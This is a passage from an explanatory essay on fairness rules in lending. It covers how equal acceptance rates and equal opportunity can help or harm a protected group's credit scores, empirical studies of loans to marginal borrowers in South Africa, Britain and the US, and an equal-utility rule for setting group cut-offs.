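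The common acceptance rate overshoots to 80% because the regulator requires equal rates but lets the lender choose the level. If the regulator could fix the rate at 60%, A would get its best outcome whatever its share of applicants, but B would be worse off.

Liu and colleagues also study a softer rule that charges the lender a penalty that grows with the difference between the two acceptance rates. As the penalty rises from zero, A's rate moves gradually from the unconstrained rate towards the rate under strict equality. A moderate penalty can be better for A than strict equality. If 180 of 1,000 applicants are in A, raising A's acceptance rate by one percentage point means 1.8 more loans. These cost the lender 0.9 if the borrowers repay with probability 0.7, and 2.7 if they repay with probability 0.5. With a penalty of 2 per percentage point, the lender would accept the first extra 20%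 of A's applicants and refuse the next 20%. A's rate would then be 60%, which is the best rate for A, and B's would stay at 80%.

Equal acceptance rates can do active harm only if the group is weaker than the one in this example. Suppose that only 20 of every 100 people in A repay with probability 0.9, while 40 repay with probability 0.3, and the rest of the example stays the same. An unconstrained lender accepts 20% of A, and the group's average score rises by 10.5 points. If A is less than a sixth of applicants, a lender bound to equal rates still accepts 80% of both groups, and A's average score falls by 12 points, leaving the group worse off than if it had received no loans.

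In general, equal acceptance does active harm if two conditions hold. First, accepting the protected group at the rate an unconstrained lender would choose for the comparison group lowers the protected group's average score. Second, the protected group is a small enough share of applicants. Liu and colleagues also prove that if an unconstrained lender accepts too few of the protected group, there is a range of group sizes in which equal acceptance helps.

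### The experiment

Whether real groups meet the conditions for active harm depends on their scores. Liu and colleagues used credit records that the Federal Reserve had analysed in its report to Congress and that Hardt and colleagues had prepared. The records contain TransRisk scores from June 2003, calculated by TransUnion, one of the three national credit-reporting agencies in the United States. According to the Federal Reserve, about a fifth of the 301,536 people in the sample had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts. Information on race came mainly from applications for Social Security cards.

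The two groups in the experiment are black people and non-Hispanic white people. On the Federal Reserve's normalised scale, the average TransRisk score was 25.6 for black people and 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people. In the Federal Reserve's figures by decile, about 30% of black people were in the lowest tenth of scores, compared with 8% of non-Hispanic white people.

Liu and colleagues estimated each group's chance of repayment at each score, counting people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on at least one account in the next 18 to 24 months. In the theory, people with the same score are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to, but the experiment uses the different chances found in the data for each group. The black group makes up 18% of applicants and the white group 82%. As before, scores are assumed to rise by 75 points after a repayment and fall by 150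 after a default. They then found the most profitable cut-offs under each rule for a lender that loses 4 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, and for one that loses 10 times as much.

| Lending rule | Default costs the lender 4 times the profit on a repaid loan | Default costs 10 times the profit |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | No active harm | No active harm |
| Equal acceptance rates | Active harm to the black group | No active harm |
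| Equal opportunity | No active harm | No active harm |

In the one case of active harm, the lender accepts so many low-scoring black applicants that the group's average score is lower than if the lender had refused them all. Under equal opportunity, the black group's average score changes by about the same amount as it would with an unconstrained lender. The group's acceptance rate is also much closer to the best rate than it is under equal acceptance.

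A lender that loses more on each default does less damage. Its break-even is 10/11, or about 91%, instead of 80%, so it accepts fewer people in both groups and the common rate is lower. Each extra loan to a risky applicant also costs it more. In the two-group example, if a default cost the lender 8 instead of 4, it would earn only 0.1 on a borrower who repays with probability 0.9, and lose 3.5 on one who repays with probability 0.5. It would then raise the common rate to 80% only if A were less than 3% of applicants, instead of less than 25%. With A at 18%, it would accept 40% of both groups, and the outcome for A would be the same as without the rule.

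Liu and colleagues point out that in the 10-to-1 case, the very strict lender also refuses many people who would gain from a loan, so a fairness rule has more room to help. The experiment therefore does not support a general claim that equal acceptance harms black borrowers. It suggests that, among lenders whose break-even is stricter than the borrower's, the risk of harm is greater when the lender's losses on a default are moderate.

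In *Supposedly Fair Classification Systems and Their Impacts*, Jorgensen, Black and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with ordinary machine-learning models in place of profit-maximising cut-offs. They simulated 100,000 people from the same data, about 12% of them black, and trained four kinds of model to predict repayment from score and race. They then applied two standard methods for making predictions fairer, with five fairness rules, and kept the score changes of +75 and −150. Most combinations did not improve the black group's average change in score, and the rest improved it only minimally. Equal acceptance raised the white group's average change in every combination, by 0.6% to 7.2%.

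The two-group example would not lead us to expect a gain for the white group. The likely reason for it is that an ordinary model accepts anyone whose predicted chance of repaying is above about 0.5. This cut-off is below the borrower's break-even of two-thirds, so the guarantee for an unconstrained lender does not cover a lender that uses it. The models were probably approving harmful loans before any fairness rule applied, and accepting fewer white applicants would have raised that group's average.

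### Equal opportunity can lend too much or too little

Equal opportunity did no active harm at either cost ratio, but the theory does not rule out such harm. In the two-group example, an unconstrained lender accepts 55% of the people in A who would repay and 88% of those in B. To accept 88% of the people in A who would repay, the lender would have to accept about 76% of the whole group. If A is less than about 19% of applicants, this is the most profitable way to comply, and A's average change falls from 21.0 to 16.5 points. Equal opportunity then does almost as much relative harm as equal acceptance, under which A's average change is 15.0 points.

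If A's share is between 19% and 25%, the two rules have opposite effects on A. Equal acceptance still leads the lender to accept 80% of A, which hurts the group. Under equal opportunity, the lender accepts 60% of A, which raises A's average change to 22.5, the highest possible. The rules differ because equal opportunity counts only repayers. An applicant who repays with probability 0.5 counts as half a repayer, but the lender still bears the full expected loss of 1.5. Lending to risky applicants is therefore an expensive way to comply, and the lender prefers to turn away some good applicants from B.

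Liu and colleagues prove a similar general result for two groups whose scores have the same distribution, except that the protected group's scores are all lower by a fixed amount. They assume that the chance of repayment rises in a straight line with the score, and that lending to everyone in the protected group who scores above its average would raise that average. Under these conditions, whenever equal acceptance raises the protected group's average score, equal opportunity does too. There is also a range of group sizes in which equal acceptance lowers that average and equal opportunity does not. The weaker version of group A, with 20 good applicants in every 100, has a differently shaped score distribution but behaves similarly. When A is between 9% and 17% of applicants, its average score falls by 12 points under equal acceptance and rises by 4.5 under equal opportunity. When A is under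 9%, its average score falls under both rules, and by 10.4 points under equal opportunity.

Equal opportunity can also do harm by reducing lending to the protected group. For this to happen, an unconstrained lender must accept a smaller share of the protected group than of the comparison group, but a larger share of its future repayers. Liu and colleagues build such a case from a protected group with very unequal scores. Here is a similar one, with a lender that again loses 4 on a default:

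- In the protected group, 60 of every 100 people repay with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1.
- In the comparison group, 70 of every 100 repay with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.7.

An unconstrained lender accepts 60% of the protected group and 70% of the comparison group. Hardly any of the people it rejects in the protected group would have repaid, so it accepts 93% of that group's repayers. In the comparison group, most of the people it rejects would have repaid, so it accepts only 75% of the repayers. Equal opportunity requires these two percentages to match, so by that standard the lender is unfair to the comparison group. Unless the protected group makes up more than about 65% of applicants, the cheapest way for the lender to comply is to cut the protected group's acceptance rate from 60% to 48%. Each person it newly rejects has a 90% chance of repaying, and the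 group's average change in score drops from 31.5 to 25.4 points.

If an unconstrained lender accepts a smaller share of the protected group than of the other group, equal acceptance never lowers that share further. Liu and colleagues found that in some populations equal acceptance does harm and equal opportunity brings improvement, while in others the reverse is true. A regulator would need to know how repayment chances are distributed in both groups to choose between the two rules. Liu and colleagues suggest aiming directly at the protected group's outcome instead.

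### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, rejection does no harm. Liu and colleagues judge its direct effect on a score to be small, and argue that the model still reflects wrongful refusals, because a group that suffers more of them falls further behind the other. They also explain how to add harm from rejection to the model. With that change, their theorems still hold if the benefit of a loan over a rejection rises with the score, and if an unconstrained lender leaves the group's average score no lower than before.

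The theorems may still hold when rejection is counted as a harm, but a particular case of harm may disappear. In the two-group example, raising A's acceptance rate from 40% to 80% lowers the average by 6 points and spares 40 people in every 100 a rejection. These effects cancel out if each rejection counts as a loss of 15 points, so equal acceptance at 80% stops doing relative harm once a rejection is a tenth as bad as a default. Fifteen points may overstate what a refused inquiry does to a credit score, but it seems a modest estimate of the harm of being unable to repair a car or pay a deposit.

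Liu and colleagues point out that many of their results hold for any measure of a group's welfare, in response to the objection that a score is a poor stand-in for well-being. This is true of the theorems, as long as the benefit of a loan rises with the chance of repayment, but the experiment's result applies only to scores. The average also doesn't show how gains and losses are distributed, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

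The changes of +75 and −150 are also assumptions, and the ratio between them matters more than their size. When A's acceptance rate rises from 40% to 80%, there are 24 more repayments and 16 more defaults per 100 applicants. The increase therefore lowers the group's average score only if a default lowers a score by more than 1.5 times as much as a repayment raises it. The assumed ratio is 2, so the average falls, but not by a wide margin. Readers can test other values with the code that Liu published as *delayedimpact*.

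A less obvious problem is that the experiment counts a serious delay on any account as a default on the new loan. For a FICO score of 620, Hardt and colleagues give an 82% chance of avoiding default on every account and a 98% chance of repaying a particular new loan. The expected gain in score is 34.5 points using the first figure and 70.5 using the second. Many of the defaults in the data would have happened whether or not the person got another loan, and in those cases being accepted didn't cause the 150-point loss. The experiment therefore probably overstates the harm from lending to people with lower scores. Using the 98% figure may understate it, because a new loan can also make it harder to keep up with old ones.

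The data have other limitations for studying lending. They cover people with credit records, who are not necessarily applying for a loan, and the TransRisk score was designed to assess existing accounts. The Federal Reserve notes that black people, younger people and people in lower-income areas were less likely to have a score. The experiment leaves out people without scores, some of whom may be good borrowers that a lender would overlook.

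Fairness rules look better when a lender consistently underestimates the protected group's scores. Liu and colleagues prove that such a lender will accept too few of the group, both when it is free to choose and when it must equalise acceptance rates. This makes an overshoot less likely. The group also starts from a worse position, so a rule that raises its acceptance rate can do more good.

The two-group example shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose the lender mistakes 20 of the 40 best applicants in A for people who repay with probability 0.7. Without a fairness rule, it accepts only the other 20, and A's average change is 10.5 points instead of 21.0. If A is under a quarter of applicants, a lender that must accept both groups at equal rates still accepts 80% of each, which gives A 15.0 points. Equal acceptance at 80%, which did relative harm when the lender judged A correctly,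 now brings an improvement of 4.5 points.

In these data, however, a lender that relied on scores alone would have overestimated black borrowers' chances of repaying. They had a higher rate of serious delays at a given score, even after the Federal Reserve allowed for differences in age, estimated income and location. The experiment avoids this overestimate by using separate repayment rates for each group, so underestimation cannot explain its result. The argument about underestimation fits recent immigrants better. Their scores were somewhat lower than their repayment record warranted, which the Federal Reserve attributed to short credit histories that resemble those of young people. A lender that relied on those scores would refuse some immigrants who would gain from a loan, so a rule that raised their acceptance rate would be more likely to help them.

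## What loans did to real borrowers near the cut-off

The claim that acceptance can hurt a borrower has so far rested on assumed numbers, such as a gain of 75 credit-score points for repaying and a loss of 150 for defaulting. Economists have tested it on real applicants near lenders' cut-offs, and the results depend on the loan. In South Africa, people whom a lender had narrowly turned down did better on average if they then got a four-month loan, even at 200% interest. In Britain, people who narrowly qualified for a payday loan, a small loan due back within weeks, later defaulted more on their other debts. The best evidence on mortgages covers average buyers rather than marginal ones. It shows that black American homeowners lose their homes more often than white ones, and that when they do, their homes sell at a bigger discount.

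### What would have happened without the loan

A loan helps a borrower if it leaves them better off than they would have been without it, but nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. A lender's records show whether accepted applicants repaid. For rejected applicants, the records usually end with the refusal, so they don't show whether those applicants would have repaid or how they fared without the money.

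Comparing borrowers with rejected applicants can give a misleading picture of a loan's effect, because lenders choose whom to accept. Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, in *How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, point out that the people a payday lender declines typically have lower incomes and worse credit histories. Those applicants would probably fare worse than the borrowers even if the loans had no effect, so a harmful loan could look helpful.

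Random approval avoids this problem because applicants who get loans and those who don't are alike on average beforehand, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the loan. A sharp cut-off works in nearly the same way. If a lender's cut-off is 600, applicants who score 599 and 600 hardly differ, but only those who score 600 get a loan. A sudden jump in later outcomes at exactly 600 is therefore an effect of lending. This method, which economists call a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect only on borrowers near the cut-off.

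In practice, some applicants above a cut-off never take the loan and some below it get one anyway. Researchers correct for this by scaling up:

effect of a loan = (difference in average outcome) ÷ (difference in the share who got a loan).

If the share of applicants with a loan is 25 percentage points higher just above the cut-off than just below it, and the average score is 5 points lower, then the loans lowered the extra borrowers' scores by an average of 20 points (5 divided by 0.25). This correction does not help if rejected applicants borrow from another lender, because the comparison is then between two groups of borrowers and any harm looks smaller than it is.

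These methods estimate the average gain from acceptance, which in the earlier notation is *p*R + (1 − *p*)D − N. They cannot separate the value of repaying from the value of defaulting, because experimenters cannot randomly assign people to default. The sign of the estimate still shows whether marginal borrowers are, on average, above or below their break-even.

### Second chances in South Africa

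For *Expanding Credit Access* (2008), Karlan and Zinman worked with a South African lender that made small loans without collateral to working people on low incomes. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict. Between September and November 2004, loan officers at eight branches assessed about 3,000 first-time applicants. They approved 1,405, classed 705 as clear rejections for reasons such as suspected fraud or a very poor credit history, and classed the other 787 as marginal rejections.

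A computer then randomly picked 325 of the marginal applicants for officers to approve. The other 462 stayed rejected. Officers had financial reasons to avoid risky loans, and only 53% of the selected applicants got a loan, against 2% of the others. The differences below compare everyone selected with everyone not selected, so the effect on those who borrowed is roughly twice as large.

Nearly all the borrowers got a four-month loan at 11.75% a month, charged on the original sum. Someone who borrowed 1,000 rand paid back 1,470. The median loan was $127, about 40% of the median borrower's monthly income.

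Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that knew nothing about the experiment completed interviews for 626 of the 787 applicants. Those selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work. Their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month, in a sample where 14% had. They also earned more, by about 16% of the median income, and were 7.4 points more likely to be above the poverty line. But chance alone would produce differences in income and poverty this large about 6% or 7% of the time. All the applicants had jobs when they applied, so the loans seem to have helped people keep them. Transport was the second most common reason for borrowing, after paying off other debts.

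Stress rose by about 8% among the selected applicants, and a combined measure of stress and depression worsened significantly for women but not for men. A summary of the experiment by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, notes that men's symptoms of depression fell even though stress rose. The mental-health results are less certain than the others because a software fault removed those questions from nearly half of the interviews. The selected applicants did slightly but significantly better on average across all the outcomes in the survey. Gains in work and income were similar for men and women, for richer and poorer applicants, and for those with better and worse credit scores.

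Borrowers gained on average even though many failed to repay. Marginal borrowers repaid 71.5% of their loans in full, compared with 76.4% for the lender's ordinary new customers. By the survey's measures, the break-even repayment rate for marginal borrowers was therefore below about 71.5%. This is consistent with the two-thirds implied by the assumed score changes. Under those assumptions, a 71.5% repayment rate would raise scores by an average of about 11 points per borrower. Actual credit scores did not change measurably after one or two years, though selected applicants were about 7 percentage points more likely to have a score.

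The marginal loans also made money, about $32 each by Karlan and Zinman's cautious estimate, because the interest rate was high. The lender earned 470 rand on every 1,000 rand lent and repaid in full. Even if defaulters paid back nothing, it would break even at a repayment probability of 1,000/1,470, or 68%, before staff costs. The two lenders in Liu and colleagues' experiment needed 80% and 91% to break even. A high interest rate therefore lets a lender profit from riskier loans, which removes some of the protection that a cautious lender gives its borrowers.

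The experiment tested lending only slightly below the usual cut-off. The lender normally accepted about 48% of new applicants. If its officers had reconsidered all 787 marginal applicants and approved 53% of them, the rate would have been about 63%. That increase is closer to group A's helpful move from 40% to 60% in the two-group example than to its harmful move from 60% to 80%. The 705 applicants classed as clear rejections received no loans, and a lender that had to match a much higher acceptance rate would have to start lending to people like them.

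### British borrowers at the cut-off

Payday loans turned out worse for marginal borrowers. Gathergood and colleagues used records that the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's consumer credit regulator, had collected from 37 lenders. These lenders made about 99% of the country's payday loans in 2012 and 2013. For eleven large lenders, the records included rejected applications and each lender's own scores and cut-offs. Applicants did not know the cut-offs, so they could not aim for them. About 1.5 million people applied for their first payday loan in those two years. The researchers could see whether people refused by one lender had borrowed from another.

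For the first two or three months, a loan slightly reduced marginal borrowers' chances of missing payments or paying overdraft charges. For the rest of the year, it caused them to default more, go over their overdraft limits more often and apply for more credit cards and personal loans. A larger share of their total debt was in default, and the defaults included debts other than the payday loan.

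In the credit-score experiment, a serious payment delay on any account counted as if the new loan had caused it. The British evidence avoids this problem by comparing applicants on either side of the cut-offs. Defaults among those just below show how many would have happened without the new loan, and applicants just above had more defaults.

Judged by their credit files, marginal payday borrowers were worse off for being accepted. But credit files don't record what the money was for, and Gathergood and colleagues accept that a loan in an emergency may be worth the trouble it causes later. They also found less harm among applicants with higher scores, as Liu and colleagues' model would predict, but this result is less reliable because it comes from directly comparing borrowers with non-borrowers. The loans were made before January 2015, when the United Kingdom capped the price of payday loans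 and limited how often a borrower could extend one.

Another British lender's customers show a different pattern. *High-Cost Debt and Borrower Reputation* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2017) studied 51,355 first-time applicants to a chain of shops that lent an average of £288 for about six months, at annual rates above 700%. Within each shop, chance largely determined which loan officer an applicant saw, and some officers approved more people than others, so luck affected who got a loan. An officer who was lenient by a typical amount raised the chance of a loan by only about two percentage points, so the estimates of the loans' effects are rough.

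For the average applicant, taking a loan lowered the credit score by 4.7% in the same quarter and by 10% after a year, or about 25 and 54 points from an average score of 539. Missed payments cannot explain the first drop, because borrowers kept up with their debts at least as well as before in that quarter. Scores probably fell because credit bureaus treat a high-cost loan as a warning sign. If so, borrowers can lose points just by being accepted, whereas in Liu and colleagues' simulation only a default lowers a score.

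Scoring just above the lender's minimum raised an applicant's chance of getting a loan by about 25 percentage points, but Liberman and colleagues found no change at that cut-off in later scores, defaults or access to credit. These applicants already had poor scores, so one more high-cost loan gave other lenders little new information. In Liu and colleagues' model, the average borrower gains and the marginal borrower is at risk, but in this study the average applicant's score fell while the marginal applicant's did not.

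The 2017 draft also reported more defaults by average applicants a year later. The published version, *High-cost debt and perceived creditworthiness* (Liberman, Paravisini and Pathania, 2020), does not include that finding. It reports lower scores and less bank credit afterwards, but no effect on repayment.

The two British results at the cut-off still conflict. Gathergood and colleagues point out that the other study covers a single lender, which had about 2.3% of the market and offered an unusually long loan. They also note that the study's data do not show whether rejected applicants borrowed elsewhere. If many did, the comparison would miss much of the harm.

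### Why the loans had different effects

| Loan | Typical size | Term | Yearly interest | Effect on marginal borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African cash loan | $127 | 4 months | 200% | More work and less hunger, more stress, no change in credit score |
| British payday loan | £260 | 17 days | About 500% | Brief relief, then more default |
| British high-cost shop loan | £288 | About 6 months | Over 700% | No measurable change in score or default |

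The interest rate alone does not explain the pattern, since the most expensive loan did no visible damage at its cut-off. The term probably matters as well. At 500% a year, borrowing £260 for 17 days costs about £60, and the whole sum falls due almost at once. The South African borrowers had four months to repay, in four equal instalments. Accepted payday customers also borrowed repeatedly, taking an average of six payday loans a year in 2013. Six loans of £260 on these terms would cost about £360 in interest.

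What rejected applicants do instead also matters. In South Africa, most of them did not find an equivalent loan elsewhere, and those selected for approval reported 28% more loans in total. Some applicants who stayed rejected lost their jobs, perhaps because they couldn't pay for a car repair. In the earlier notation, N was low, which makes acceptance look good even if default is costly. British payday customers often already had overdrafts and other credit, and the new loan led them to borrow more.

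Part of the contrast comes from what the researchers measured. Karlan and Zinman asked about jobs and food, while the British researchers used credit files. Credit files alone would have shown little benefit in South Africa, and a household survey might have found some benefit in Britain. Even so, the South African loans did no detectable damage to credit scores over two years, while the payday loans increased defaults within one year.

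American research on payday loans is just as divided. Gathergood and colleagues cite some studies that found access to the loans led to more missed bills and bankruptcies, and others that found it helped people cope with disasters and emergencies.

Even a small loan can do harm through its monthly payments. Burke, Jamison and colleagues encouraged a random selection of people to take out credit-builder loans, which people use to improve their credit scores. The lender typically keeps the money in an account until the borrower has paid the instalments, so the borrower makes payments without getting any cash up front. On average, scores did not change, but the loans caused borrowers to fall behind on debts they already had.

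Whether a loan seems to have helped a borrower can also depend on when the outcome is measured. In *Winners and Losers of Marketplace Lending*, Chava and Paradkar followed about a million borrowers on an American online lending platform. After people took out a loan, their credit-card balances fell by 47% on average and their credit scores rose by 19 points. Anyone who checked only at that stage would have judged the loan a success. But banks later offered these borrowers more credit, and card defaults rose significantly. The results are for average borrowers, and they come from comparing borrowers with neighbours who had similar credit records, so some of the effect may reflect who chose to borrow.

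### More defaults and costlier defaults

Fadina and Schmidt's mortgage example gives default the same value in both groups, so the utility gap comes entirely from how often people default. Groups can also differ in how much a default costs them. Kermani and Wong (2021), in *Racial Disparities in Housing Returns*, measured both for American homeowners. They linked sale records to mortgage applications for 13.6 million home purchases, nearly all made between 2000 and 2014, and followed the homes until 2020. They counted foreclosures and short sales as distressed sales. In a short sale, the lender lets the owner sell for less than the outstanding mortgage.

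| | Black owners | Hispanic owners | White owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a distressed sale | 22.2% | 26.7% | 11.7% |
| Yearly return without a distressed sale | 3.8% | 5.7% | 4.2% |
| Yearly return with a distressed sale | −11.1% | −13.5% | −7.5% |
| Yearly return, all owners | 0.5% | 0.6% | 2.8% |

Returns here are yearly changes in the home's price, before mortgage costs. Among owners who had no distressed sale, black owners had almost the same returns as white owners, and Hispanic owners had higher returns. Nearly all of the gap comes from distressed sales, which were about twice as common among black and Hispanic owners as among white owners and also caused them larger losses.

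The table's figures roughly separate the two causes. If black owners had distressed sales only as often as white owners, the gap between the two groups would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.8. If black owners had distressed sales as often as they do now but lost only as much as white owners each time, the gap would fall to 1.5. Kermani and Wong compared people who bought in the same county and year, and found that equalising the frequency of distressed sales alone would remove about 85% of the remaining black-white gap.

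A distressed home sold for 28% less than its estimated value if the owner was white, and for 39% less if the owner was black. Most of this difference is between neighbourhoods, rather than between homes in the same neighbourhood. It adds a second term to the utility gap. When both groups have the same acceptance rate,

utility gap = acceptance rate × [(difference in repayment rates) × (R − comparison group's D) + (protected group's default rate) × (comparison group's D − protected group's D)].

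In the mortgage example, the first term gives the same gap of 6,000 as before. Suppose that a default also lowers the sale price of the protected group's homes by a further 11% of the original price, or 33,000 on a house costing 300,000. The second term is then 0.80 × 0.10 × 33,000, or 2,640, and the gap grows to 8,640. A gap would remain even if both groups defaulted equally often. The protected group's break-even chance of repaying would also rise from 20% to about 34%, so an applicant with a 30% chance would lose by being accepted if they were in the protected group, but gain if they were in the other group.

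This calculation assumes that the owner bears the whole discount. In more than half of the foreclosures on black and white owners, the home was worth more than the mortgage, so a discount could destroy the owner's money. In the others, part of the loss fell on the lender. Kermani and Wong therefore also calculated the return on the money that owners had put in, allowing for mortgage payments and the rent they saved. After a distressed sale, this return was similar for black and white owners, at −47% and −45% a year, probably because the sale wiped out most of the owner's stake either way. For Hispanic owners it was −62%. The higher cost of default is therefore a clearer disadvantage for Hispanic owners, while the main problem for black owners is how often they default.

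### Easier mortgages and the limits of a cut-off

Because all these owners had obtained a mortgage, their returns do not show how rejected applicants fared or whether the marginal buyer lost, though they help to put values on repaying and defaulting. The nearest thing to a lower cut-off in the data is the American credit boom of the early 2000s, when private lenders loosened their standards. Loans through the government-backed channels of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the Federal Housing Administration did not expand in the same way. Kermani and Wong found that homes bought with the looser loans had far more distressed sales in the recession that followed, and they attribute more than half of the increase in the racial gap in distressed sales to the expansion of credit. This is evidence of harm from easier lending just before house prices collapsed, and the results might be different in a calmer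 period.

Equal access to mortgages would not have closed the wealth gap in these conditions. Kermani and Wong estimated that if black households bought their first homes at the same rates and ages as white households, the gap in housing wealth at retirement would shrink by about 1%, compared with 37% if they earned the same returns on their homes.

Better screening would help only partly, because only about half of the racial gap in distress is associated with credit risk that lenders can observe. The rest is harder to screen for. On adjustable-rate loans, when the monthly payment rose by 10%, the share of borrowers at least 90 days behind rose by about 3 percentage points among white borrowers, 4.5 among black borrowers and 7 among Hispanic borrowers. Information available when the loan was made predicted very little of this difference. In the published version, Kermani and Wong (2026)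 trace much of the gap in distress to differences in ready savings and income stability, which lenders observe imperfectly. A cut-off therefore treats applicants with the same estimated repayment probability alike, even though their real risks may differ.

Lenders and governments can help borrowers who get into difficulty without having to predict who they will be. Kermani and Wong found that changing the terms of a struggling borrower's mortgage, such as by lowering the monthly payments, raised housing returns for black, Hispanic and white owners alike. Black and Hispanic owners would benefit more as groups because a larger share of them get into difficulty. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many American borrowers could pause their payments, and governments suspended foreclosures. The black-white gap in distressed sales was half as large in the nine months after March 2020 as in the nine months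 before. Such measures can make a mortgage worth having for borrowers who are less likely to repay, so a lender could accept more of the protected group before an additional loan did harm.

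## A rule that sets cut-offs so that both groups gain equally

Equal acceptance rates can hurt a protected group because they don't account for how loans affect borrowers. *Protecting the Protected Group* (Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz, 2019; revised 2021) proposes a rule based on this benefit to borrowers, under which both groups must have the same group utility. If the regulator knows how loans affect borrowers, the rule never hurts the worse-off group, but it may not help that group either. In the two-group example, the lender usually complies by halving its lending to group B, and group A gains nothing. If the regulator is wrong about these effects, the rule can hurt the group it is meant to protect.

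### The rule and its special cases

The regulator assigns a utility to each outcome, with rejection at zero, and requires the two groups to have equal utility. The lender then chooses both groups' acceptance rates to maximize profit while meeting that requirement. In the mortgage calculation, the bank changed only one group's rate.

Requiring equal acceptance rates is a special case of this rule. If the regulator assigns a utility of 1 to every loan, repaid or not, a group's utility is its acceptance rate. To get equal opportunity, the regulator assigns 0 to a default and 1 divided by the share of the group who would repay to a repaid loan. In the two-group example, 66% of A and 82% of B would repay, so a repaid loan has a utility of about 1.52 in A and 1.22 in B. The 2019 version leaves out this scaling. Without it, the rule equalises the share of each group's applicants who get a loan and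 repay it, which differs from equal opportunity whenever one group repays more often than the other.

A regulator who imposes equal acceptance is therefore acting as if defaulting were as good for the borrower as repaying, while one who imposes equal opportunity is acting as if defaulting were no worse than being refused. Ben-Porat and colleagues suggest that a regulator could also weight repaid loans by their size, or allow for different interest rates and repayment periods.

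If rejection is counted as zero, the rule equalises what the groups gain from lending, regardless of where they started. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this simplification makes no difference if the groups would be equally well off without loans. That condition does not hold for credit scores in the United States, where black and white applicants have different averages. If both groups gained the same number of points, the gap between their averages would not change.

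The lender also has to know each applicant's group, because each group has its own cut-off. A ban on using this information can hurt everyone. In an example from the 2019 version, the lender sees whether each applicant has a certain trait. Applicants with the trait repay with probability 2/3 in one group and 1/3 in the other, and the probabilities are reversed for applicants without it. Suppose the groups are the same size and the lender requires a 60% chance of repayment. If it can use group membership, it lends to half of each group. If it can't, every applicant appears to have a 50% chance of repaying, and nobody gets a loan.

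### How the lender finds its cut-offs

The lender first works out, for each group separately, the highest profit it can make at every level of group utility. Its profit from group A is highest when the group's utility is 21.0 points, and it can raise that utility to the maximum of 22.5 only by making loans that lose money. In group B, it reaches a utility of 21.0 points by accepting 40 of the 80 good applicants.

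It then adds up the two groups' profits at each common level, allowing for how many applicants each group has, and picks the level with the highest total:

| Utility in both groups | Profit per applicant in A | Profit per applicant in B | Total profit, 180 of 1,000 applicants in A | Total profit, 100 of 1,000 applicants in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 100 | 100 |
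| 21.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 200 | 200 |
| 22.5 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 194 | 203 |
| More than 22.5 | Impossible | Up to 0.40 | Impossible | Impossible |

The lender's profit from each group rises with that group's utility up to the level an unconstrained lender would choose, and then falls. There is only one peak because a lender can mix two policies by lottery and get the average of their profits and utilities. The peaks are at utilities of 21.0 for group A and 42.0 for group B. Raising the common level increases the lender's profit from both groups below 21.0 and reduces it for both above 42.0, so the best common level lies between the two peaks. Ben-Porat and colleagues use this argument to prove that the worse-off group never loses from the rule and the better-off group never gains.

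Finally, the lender turns the chosen level into decisions about individual applicants. It accepts an applicant when

π(x, G) > λ_G × u(x, G).

Here G is the applicant's group and x is everything else the lender knows about the applicant. The lender's expected profit on the loan is π, and u is the applicant's expected utility according to the regulator's numbers. The multiple λ_G (lambda) is the same for everyone in a group. It equals the slope of that group's profit curve, which is how much the lender's highest profit per applicant changes when group utility rises by one point. If the two sides are equal for some applicants, the lender accepts as many of them as it needs to reach the common level.

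With no fairness rule, λ is zero and the lender accepts anyone who brings a profit. Under the rule, λ is positive in the better-off group, so an applicant's profit must cover a charge for each point of utility. In the worse-off group, λ is zero or negative, and a negative λ works like a credit that offsets a loss.

For an applicant who repays with probability *p*, profit in the two-group example is 5*p* − 4 and utility is 225*p* − 150. Solving for *p* gives

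cut-off = (4 − 150λ)/(5 − 225λ).

The cut-off is 0.8 when λ is zero. In group B, λ is 1/105 and the cut-off rises to 0.9, where the lender accepts some of the good applicants and refuses the rest. In group A, λ is −1/15 and the cut-off falls to 0.7. A's cut-off never falls below 2/3, the borrower's break-even point, however negative λ becomes. Under equal acceptance, every loan has a utility of 1, so the formula becomes (4 + λ)/5 and has no such limit. A λ of −1.5 lowers the cut-off to 0.5, where loans do harm.

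When there are few types of applicant, a computer can solve the problem with linear programming, a standard method for maximising a total under fixed constraints. The two-group example has six unknowns, one acceptance rate for each type of applicant in each group. For richer data, Ben-Porat and colleagues search for the best common level. Total profit has a single peak, so the program can compare two levels, discard the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeat. An approximate answer may leave a small gap between the groups. The 2019 version closes the gap by reducing the acceptance rate for every type of applicant in the better-off group by the same proportion.

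### The result for groups A and B

| Rule, and A's share of applicants | Accepted in A | Accepted in B | Average change in A | Average change in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule, any share | 40% | 80% | +21.0 | +42.0 |
| Equal utility, A over an eighth | 40% | 40% | +21.0 | +21.0 |
| Equal utility, A under an eighth | 60% | 43% | +22.5 | +22.5 |

Above 21.0 points, each further point costs the lender 1/15 per applicant in A and earns it 1/105 per applicant in B. The cost is seven times the gain, so the lender goes higher only if B has more than seven times as many applicants as A, which means A makes up less than an eighth of all applicants.

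Suppose 180 of 1,000 applicants are in A. To comply with the equal-gain rule, the lender refuses 328 people in B, each with a 90% chance of repaying and an expected gain of 52.5 points. No one in A gets a loan they would not have had without the rule. The lender's profit falls from 364 to 200. Accepting 80% of each group would have left the lender with 292 but made A worse off.

With only 100 applicants in group A, they do gain from the rule, by a total of 150 points, while the 900 applicants in group B lose 17,550. Group B therefore loses 117 points for each point that A gains.

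The rule does more good when equal acceptance would overshoot. The weaker version of group A, with 20 good applicants in every 100, lost 12 points under equal acceptance. Under equal utility, it keeps at least the 10.5 points it would have with an unconstrained lender. But B's gain has to fall to the same level, and if A makes up more than an eighth of applicants, the lender accepts only 20% of B. The other group loses more under this rule when the protected group has fewer good borrowers.

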